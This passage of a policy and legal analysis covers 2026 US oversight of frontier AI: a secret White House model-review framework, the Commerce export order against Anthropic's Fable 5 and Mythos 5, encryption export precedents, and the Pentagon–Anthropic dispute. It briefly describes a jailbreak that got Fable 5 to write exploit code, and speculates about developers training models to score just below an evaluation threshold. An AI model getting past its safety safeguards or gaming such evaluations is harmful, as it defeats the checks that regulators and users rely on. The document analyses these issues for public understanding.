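Critics of the new arrangement worry that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Loesel fears nearly the opposite, that reviewers will demand more and more from companies, but in both cases political officials would override the evaluators. Supporters argue that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. It might, but a formal reporting line could do the same and would leave a clearer record. With an informal one, less might be written down, as when White House lawyers asked Ellen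 Knight to phone them about John Bolton's book instead of sending emails.

### Seven secret pages

On August 3 the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day its staff went through the document with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Other developers, members of Congress and allied governments could only guess at the terms (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

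The framework reportedly exempts lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). If so, coverage doesn't depend on hacking skill alone. In July CAISI had found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An exemption is convenient for open-source developers, but it is odd as a security rule, because early testing matters more when a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

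Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it regards as abuses of presidential power, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, with exemptions for several kinds of secrets. The group sued four agencies on September 1. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says that frontier models should undergo rigorous tests. The group objects that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight, which companies can release products and which customers can use them.

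Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order a search by September 15 and the release of documents by the end of that month. Instead, the two sides reached an agreement, and the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record. These were the framework, the terms for companies that join a new clearinghouse for software flaws, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The government answered on October 30 that it had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list that the government had to provide:

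| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

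The list's description of the messages refers to partners "cleared" for access before release, which supports Altman's account of how the GPT-5.6 preview worked. The first message dates from the day before that preview began and the last from ten weeks after the general launch, so officials were still clearing partners after GPT-5.6 was open to everyone. They identified the partners from confidential lists of some AI companies' customers, which had gone to the National Cyber Director's office in the White House.

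The government cited one record for the framework's legal authority, a draft order dated three days after the canceled signing. That leaves critics no statute to examine, but it doesn't prove that officials lacked legal authority, since they may have relied on powers they considered obvious.

No court ruling on the government's reasons had appeared by early November, and no public version of the framework has surfaced since. Outsiders can't enforce the classification order directly, but the suit may still matter because a judge in a freedom-of-information case can inspect a document privately and decide whether officials classified it properly. Judges usually defer to the government on this question, so Protect Democracy has a difficult case.

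### The case for secrecy

The government asserts in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This could plausibly be true of some details. If the benchmark leaked, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, or accidentally include the test tasks in its training data. An attacker could learn which techniques the government doesn't test for. Hackers who wanted an unreleased model could use a list of trusted partners to identify which companies to break into. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models.

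Companies may also want confidentiality, so that competitors don't learn who their customers are or when a new model is due. This is a serious consideration because the program is voluntary, and companies might stop lending models to officials who couldn't keep such information private.

These arguments justify hiding the test tasks, the exact threshold and the partners' names, but they don't obviously justify hiding who makes each decision, how long a review may take, what officials may test or whether a company can object. Knowing a review's deadline wouldn't help a hacker. AISI has published the number of steps in The Last Ones, its token budget and the models' results without publishing a working attack.

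The government might reply that a seven-page document could mix harmless rules with classified details, leaving little to release after redaction. Only someone who has read it can say whether it does. The government's claim that the framework is also exempt as internal deliberation is harder to understand, because officials had finished the document and gone through it with companies.

Secrecy also hurts competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A small company that may need a review next year can't prepare for it or tell whether its larger competitors are getting better terms. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework.

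### No known demand about content

No evidence has emerged that officials used these reviews to ask a company to change what its model says about politics. The reported reasons for the GPT-5.6 request all concern security. OpenAI criticized the government's control over its customers during the preview, so it might also have objected to a political demand. But a company that had agreed to such a demand would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

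Protect Democracy's suit probably wouldn't settle the question even if the group won. Its narrowed request covers the framework and the documents that identify trusted partners, but not everything else officials wrote to the companies. The suit would reveal a demand about political answers only if one of those records contained it, and a demand made by phone would leave no record to disclose.

Early users of GPT-5.6 could have looked for signs of such a demand by asking the model the same political questions at the start of the preview and again after the general launch. A change in the answers wouldn't show who had wanted it, because companies adjust their models for many reasons. But if the answers had stayed the same, that would be fairly good evidence that the government's 13 days with OpenAI had not altered the model's politics.

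## Export controls: encryption code in the 1990s, Anthropic's models in 2026

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power to license AI models, but the Commerce Department already had licensing power under export law. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the department used that power against two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew them from all customers.

Export rules normally work through lists of technical parameters, such as the speed of a computer or the length of an encryption key. These parameters are politically neutral, but the lists are a weaker barrier against viewpoint control than that suggests. In the 1990s the rules required an American mathematician to get a license before putting source code online, and the 2026 action on Anthropic's models didn't use the list at all.

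### Lists, licenses and exclusions

The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses.

BIS describes many of the items on its Commerce Control List by measurable properties. The encryption entry, for example, covers the most common kind of cipher if its key is longer than 56 bits. An exporter looks up the item, then checks the destination, customer and intended use to find out whether the sale needs a license. BIS uses the label "EAR99" for items under its jurisdiction that are not on the list, and exporters can send most of these to most countries without a license.

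Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the *deemed export* rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled designs to a French colleague has exported them to France.

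If this rule covered all technical knowledge, professors would need licenses to teach. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* therefore excludes published information and software, university courses, open patents, and the results of *fundamental research*, meaning research that scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to keep confidential. It also excludes printed books, newspapers, films and sheet music. These exclusions depend on whether the information is open or what form it takes, not on the author's opinions.

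Encryption has long been a partial exception. Even in August 2026, a printed book of encryption source code was outside the export rules, while the same code on a disk could fall under them.

### Bernstein's source code

In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it and the source code that implemented it, and to discuss both with other cryptographers. In 1992 he asked the department whether he needed a license, and it said he did. He asked again the next year, submitting the paper, the code and the instructions as separate items, and got the same answer. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that he could publish the paper freely.

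Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and then that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. By the second ruling, President Clinton had moved civilian encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Bernstein challenged the Commerce rules too, and Patel struck them down in 1997 for the same reasons.

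In May 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system for encryption exports failed the test the Supreme Court had set for film boards in *Freedman*. Commerce officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, which the panel thought gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal a refusal within the department, with no firm deadline for a decision, but couldn't take it to court.

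The dissenting judge thought that source code is mainly functional, and that a rule against exporting it is like a rule against exporting a machine. The majority answered that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

The 1999 ruling isn't binding, though people often cite it as if it settled the matter. The appeals court withdrew the opinion that September, when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government's lawyers said they wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

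### Junger's website

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post some short encryption programs on his website to show students how they work. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his materials. Officials told him that four of his five programs needed a license. They would let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but an electronic copy might need a license.

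The State Department had drawn the same line a few years earlier for an engineer named Philip Karn. It let him export a well-known book on cryptography but not a floppy disk of source code printed in the book. The government reasoned that a foreign buyer could run the disk at once but would have to type in the code from the book. The two did differ in function, but only slightly for anyone who could scan the printed code.

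A district judge ruled against Junger in 1998, finding that encryption source code is mostly functional. In April 2000 the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighboring states reversed that ruling. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which communicates with those who can. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government can restrict what the code does if it has a substantial reason. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules met that standard, because the rules had just changed.

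*Junger v. Daley* is therefore the appeals ruling from this period that still stands. It supports the claim that source code is speech but doesn't establish that an export license for speech needs *Freedman*'s safeguards.

### From permission to notice

Under the January 2000 rules, anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online without a license if they emailed the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped the email requirement for code that uses standard methods.

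The lawsuits were one reason for the change. American software companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who could offer stronger encryption. After the change, the government still learned what cryptographers were publishing, but officials no longer decided whether they could publish it.

There is little sign that officials in the encryption cases cared about anyone's opinions. A bank, a civil libertarian and an admirer of the NSA all needed a license to export the same program. But the rules gave officials some control over what a mathematician could publish, under a standard so loose that nobody could have proved favoritism if it had occurred.

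### Files for printing a gun

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by the gun-rights activist Cody Wilson, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. The State Department then told Wilson to take them down while it considered whether they were military technical data. Two years later, it concluded that some of them were.

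Wilson's company sued in 2015 and lost its request for a preliminary injunction the next year. The appeals court reasoned much like the judge who had stopped the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. Wrongly keeping the files offline would delay the company for a while, but wrongly allowing their release could not be undone. The court didn't decide whether the files were protected speech.

In 2018, under a new administration, the government settled with the company and agreed to let it publish the same files that the previous administration had called a danger to national security. A group of states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the release a day before it was due. The government's reversal shows that a license requirement can depend heavily on who is in office, even when the item is a hardware design.

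The Commerce Department's 2020 rule is better designed. It covers files for a working gun, or for its frame or receiver, if someone posts them online ready to load into a machine that makes the part. The criterion is what the file does, so Wilson and his opponents can publish any argument about homemade guns without asking permission. A court can check whether a file meets the criterion by loading it into a printer.

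States challenged that rule and the State Department's companion rule. In 2021 an appeals court ruled against the states, two to one, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The court relied on two statutes, one of which Commerce used against Anthropic.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, for finding and fixing security holes.

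At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg News report reprinted by News Times, quotes the main demand from a copy Bloomberg obtained. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to provide it to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

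The letter didn't restrict access by Americans, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its own foreign employees lost access too, and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some of them might be the researchers needed to fix the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

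Lawyers call this kind of notice an *"is informed" letter*. BIS uses it to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for something that didn't require one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS usually sends these letters to makers of chips or chipmaking equipment, telling them they need a license to deal with particular Chinese customers. Such letters often come before a public rule. Just Security calls the breadth of this one "unprecedented".

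Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows BIS to require a license for an item if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries, or serve certain military uses there. The letter also covered Canadians and Japanese, and Harvard Law Review found that it did not specify which military use the models would serve.

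The government could answer that a ban on only a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian spy can open an account through a company in Canada. But the same is true of nearly everything sold online. The regulation also tells officials to review license applications with a presumption of denial, so Lutnick's license requirement was, on its face, close to a ban.

### What Amazon's researchers found

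The letter's demands are documented, but the reason for them is less certain because the government never published its evidence. Both sides agree that someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor that supplies much of its computing power, found it.

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's side as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner showed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reports that an official it doesn't name also said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

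Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. It said the technique was little more than giving the model a particular program's code and asking it to fix the flaws. According to the company, this had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

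Anthropic's longer account on June 30 added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the government's alarm easier to understand. But Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no uplift over models already available. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but if it was wrong, the government could have shown that with its own test. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for such evidence in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

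US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before its release. They knew that the underlying model was very good at hacking, and they did not stop the launch. So the new information in June, on which the government acted, was about what the model would refuse to do, not what it was capable of. The requests in question were about software flaws, but nothing in the letter would have limited such an order to requests of that kind.

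### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let listed organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate. According to Reddie (2026), the permission covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

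Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The settlement therefore made the product somewhat less useful to programmers. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that about the old ones, the order is harder to justify, but Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's opinion.

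The company also made broader commitments to the government: earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, computing power for official tests, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks.

The government's descriptions of the settlement are vaguer. Lutnick's second letter mentions a commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. He also wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Among AI researchers, alignment means that a model behaves as its developers or users intend. Lutnick didn't define the word. He may have meant only that Fable would no longer help foreign hackers, but the word could also cover the model's answers about tariffs or Taiwan. All the changes to the model that Anthropic has described concern hacking.

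### Is using a model an export?

A user who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, which stay on servers. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that this counts as releasing the model. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to it, doesn't necessarily release the technology inside. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the source code.

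The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, since object code doesn't become a controlled release just because someone could reverse engineer it.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. A model's answer with instructions for building one might therefore itself be an export. This argument would give officials a fairly narrow power over particular dangerous answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including harmless output such as recipes and poems.

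In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its members also doubted the existing law covered it. They may, however, only have wanted to remove uncertainty.

Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software, because anyone could subscribe to Fable 5. That argument would not have applied to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Anthropic had not published either model's weights, and a company that does publish them has a much stronger claim to the exclusion. The rule makes sense for ideas, since officials can't recall an article that people have already read, but for models it gives the most legal protection to releases that nobody can reverse.

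### Criteria and reasons

| | Encryption rules before 2000 | Anthropic directive, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the license requirement | A public list entry for encryption software | A private letter that named two models |
| Who had to comply | Anyone exporting such software | One company |
| Standard for granting a license | Consistency with national security and foreign policy | Presumption of denial under the cited regulation |
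| Reason given to the applicant | The code fell under the list entry | None beyond the legal citations |
| How it ended | The government changed the rules for everyone | The government withdrew the requirement for one company |

Bernstein and Junger knew which rule applied to them. They could point to other programs under the same entry and argue that their own code was different. Anthropic had only a citation to a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Its staff had to infer from conversations that the problem was a jailbreak, and no published standard specified which jailbreaks would lead to a recall. The company objected that applying the standard used in its case to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably an exaggeration, but researchers do find narrow jailbreaks in every company's models.

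Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a standard for judging jailbreaks. Evaluators would score a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people could discover it. A political opinion can't affect any of these scores. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique Amazon found would score very low on added ability. A regulator shouldn't simply adopt a standard written by the companies it supervises, but the government could have used a similar one in June to explain its decision.

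### What a court can review

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually requires them to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, and lets a court overturn a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Congress exempted export control from nearly all of this. The exemption is in the current U.S. Code and was also in the older export law, as printed in the U.S. Code (2000). According to a National Academies Press volume, the older law was the only major export statute that shielded Commerce's actions this way.

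The exemption did not stop Bernstein or Junger, because they relied on the Constitution, and courts don't lightly assume that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims. But it stopped the states that challenged the rules on gun files, because they mainly argued that officials had made a poorly reasoned decision, and the exemption prevents judges from reviewing that reasoning.

An AI company in Anthropic's position could therefore sue on the grounds that the government violated its free speech or punished it for its views. It would have much more trouble with the simpler complaint that the evidence was bad. This is awkward because officials who want to punish a company will rarely admit it, and weak evidence for their stated reason is often the best sign that they had another.

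The U.S. Code section on emerging technology, which Lutnick also cited, sets a further limit by requiring a public comment period in the process for identifying such technology. Commerce may impose interim controls on identified technology by informing a person that a license is required. There is no public record that the government had identified these two models, and the four representatives asked whether the department had gone through the identification process before it acted. Commerce might argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for months of comments, but the text allows these controls on technology that the government has already identified.

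The only court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells software to lawyers. It relied on Anthropic's models and had programmers in Canada. Legion sued on June 23, arguing among other things that giving someone access to a model isn't an export. The restriction was gone a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

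No judge ruled on the question because Anthropic, which had recently filed for an initial public offering, chose to negotiate. This made sense for the company because Bernstein's case took eight years and a frontier model may be obsolete in one. But it means the government can stop a model for 18 days, obtain changes and promises, and lift the order before officials have to defend it in court. *Freedman* would have required the officials to go to court themselves, quickly, and prove their case.

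### Does a parameter list keep viewpoint out?

A list of controlled products gives the government's critics considerable protection, as long as officials have to use it. The length of an encryption key doesn't depend on its maker's opinions. To harm a critic through the list, an official would have to write an entry that covered the critic's product, and that entry would also cover every similar product, including those made by the administration's friends.

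AI models briefly had such an entry. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was crude, because a model trained with less computing power can still be good at hacking, but it applied to every developer equally. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation. When officials became worried about a model a year later, they had no parameter to apply.

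They could instead have used the procedure in the export rules that lets BIS put an item under temporary control while it decides how to classify it. In January 2020 BIS did this for software that helps train neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images. The entry was public, described the software by its functions and expired after a year unless BIS renewed it. BIS could act just as quickly against a dangerous model, but the entry would have to describe the danger and would also cover competitors' models with the same ability.

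With an "is informed" letter, officials can avoid this discipline by naming a product instead of describing it. The regulation that Lutnick cited still limits the reasons for sending one. A chatbot's rudeness about the president, for example, isn't a lawful reason. But if officials don't have to state the facts behind their reason, and a court can't easily ask for them, the limit depends mostly on the officials' honesty.

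It is hard to determine whether officials had a political motive in June. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skill. MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California found in August that the Pentagon's separate measures were unlawful retaliation. A divided appeals panel in Washington later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

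On the other side, the warning came from Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. Officials lifted the order once the company had fixed the specific problem, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to ruin it. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against the Mythos model may have been legitimate.

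The security concern was probably real, and hostility toward the company may have made officials quicker to act on it. With a public entry, outsiders could have tested this by checking whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says has the same capabilities, also met its description.

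## The "woke AI" order and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Commerce Department acted as a regulator when it restricted Anthropic's models. The federal government is also a large customer for AI, and in that role it has openly judged companies by what their models say and by how the companies let officials use them. In July 2025 President Trump set political standards for the chatbots that agencies buy. In early 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a security risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

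Neither dispute began with a dangerous-capability evaluation, but officials who buy models can also receive the results of such evaluations and may use them for purposes the evaluators did not intend.

### Two principles for federal chatbots

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

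The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, the Pope and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Federal contracts must require compliance. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. But the order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality principle through disclosure, for example by publishing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. A company might therefore be able to keep a slant if it discloses it to customers. China's filing test is much stricter, because a company can't pass it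 by disclosing that its chatbot criticizes the Communist Party.

### What vendors have to show

In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, a vendor has to provide its acceptable use policy, materials to help users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. Developers typically use these cards to describe a model's training, risks and test scores.

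An agency may ask for more if its planned use seems to need it:

- the system prompt, and training choices that affect accuracy
- the types of output that the vendor's safety filters restrict
- the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- any training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government

A tester using paired prompts might ask for a joke about a politician from each party and check whether the model treats the requests alike. Neither this test nor the balanced list in AISI's persuasion study requires an official answer to the political question. The request about safety filters is riskier for a company because the company would disclose refusals to help with a virus together with refusals to write an offensive joke.

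Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation at least keeps officials from writing the questions. But OMB sets no passing score, so each agency decides whether a vendor's answers are good enough, with about as few standards to follow as Lakewood's mayor had when deciding on permits for newspaper racks.

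OMB tells agencies to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains that contractors who falsely certify compliance can face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of a false statement.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to change their purchasing rules. The Energy Department has since written a clause that its contractors must pass on to subcontractors at every tier. A developer that has never signed a contract with the government may therefore have to follow the principles because of a customer's contract. Tillipman gives no example of an agency ending a contract over a model's answers. The known effects are changes to contract language, and outsiders can't tell how far developers have adjusted their models in anticipation. The guidance expires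 in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Can a buyer insist on neutrality?

Under the order's reasoning, the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This argument has considerable merit. When an agency puts a chatbot on its website, the answers are in effect the agency's own, and it doesn't have to pay for answers it considers false. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else.

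The order takes a side in describing neutrality. It names DEI as a dogma but doesn't name a conservative one. Its definition of DEI begins with suppressing facts about race or sex, which nobody would defend in a reference tool, but also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". Social scientists study unconscious bias and disagree about what the research shows. A model that summarized this research fairly would satisfy the first principle, but a hostile official could cite the definition to argue that it had violated the second. OMB's guidance is more even-handed because it omits the definition, but the order still contains it, and a later president could replace DEI with a conservative dogma.

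The order also affects customers outside the government. It concerns how developers build their models, and they often sell the same model to agencies and to the public, so a company that retrained a model to win a federal contract might change its answers for everyone. A brief supporting Anthropic (Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, 2026) invokes the rule against *unconstitutional conditions*, under which officials may decide what a program pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. The brief cites a 2013 case in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not require health groups to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for AIDS funding. A separate government version of a model, with its own instructions, would mostly avoid this problem.

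### Two limits on Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over how officials could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and strike it without a human decision.

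For two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

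On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He promised troops "a better and more patriotic service". The formal designation followed on March 3.

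Despite the president's choice of words, neither of the disputed terms had anything to do with Claude's answers about race, sex or politics.

### The security rationale

The Pentagon relied on two laws that let it exclude suppliers who might compromise its computer systems. Both cover sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. One requires a risk that an "adversary" will do either or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other is broader because it applies to "any person" and includes the words "otherwise manipulate".

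The main evidence was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Anthropic answered that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before it is installed. The government did not dispute this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

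The government has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier creates an operational risk simply by being able to withhold access to critical technology or set conditions on it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call, but that is a reason to buy from another supplier, which nobody disputes the Pentagon may do.

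### The rulings

The two laws led to separate cases because challenges under the broader one must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the narrower law while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the exclusion under the broader law |
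| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, due process and most other claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion under the broader law, 2–1 |

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Judge Rita Lin found that it had shown all three. Hegseth and Michael had both cited the company's public statements, and the government punished the company a day after Amodei made his. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it had failed to prove this.

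Lin also thought that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

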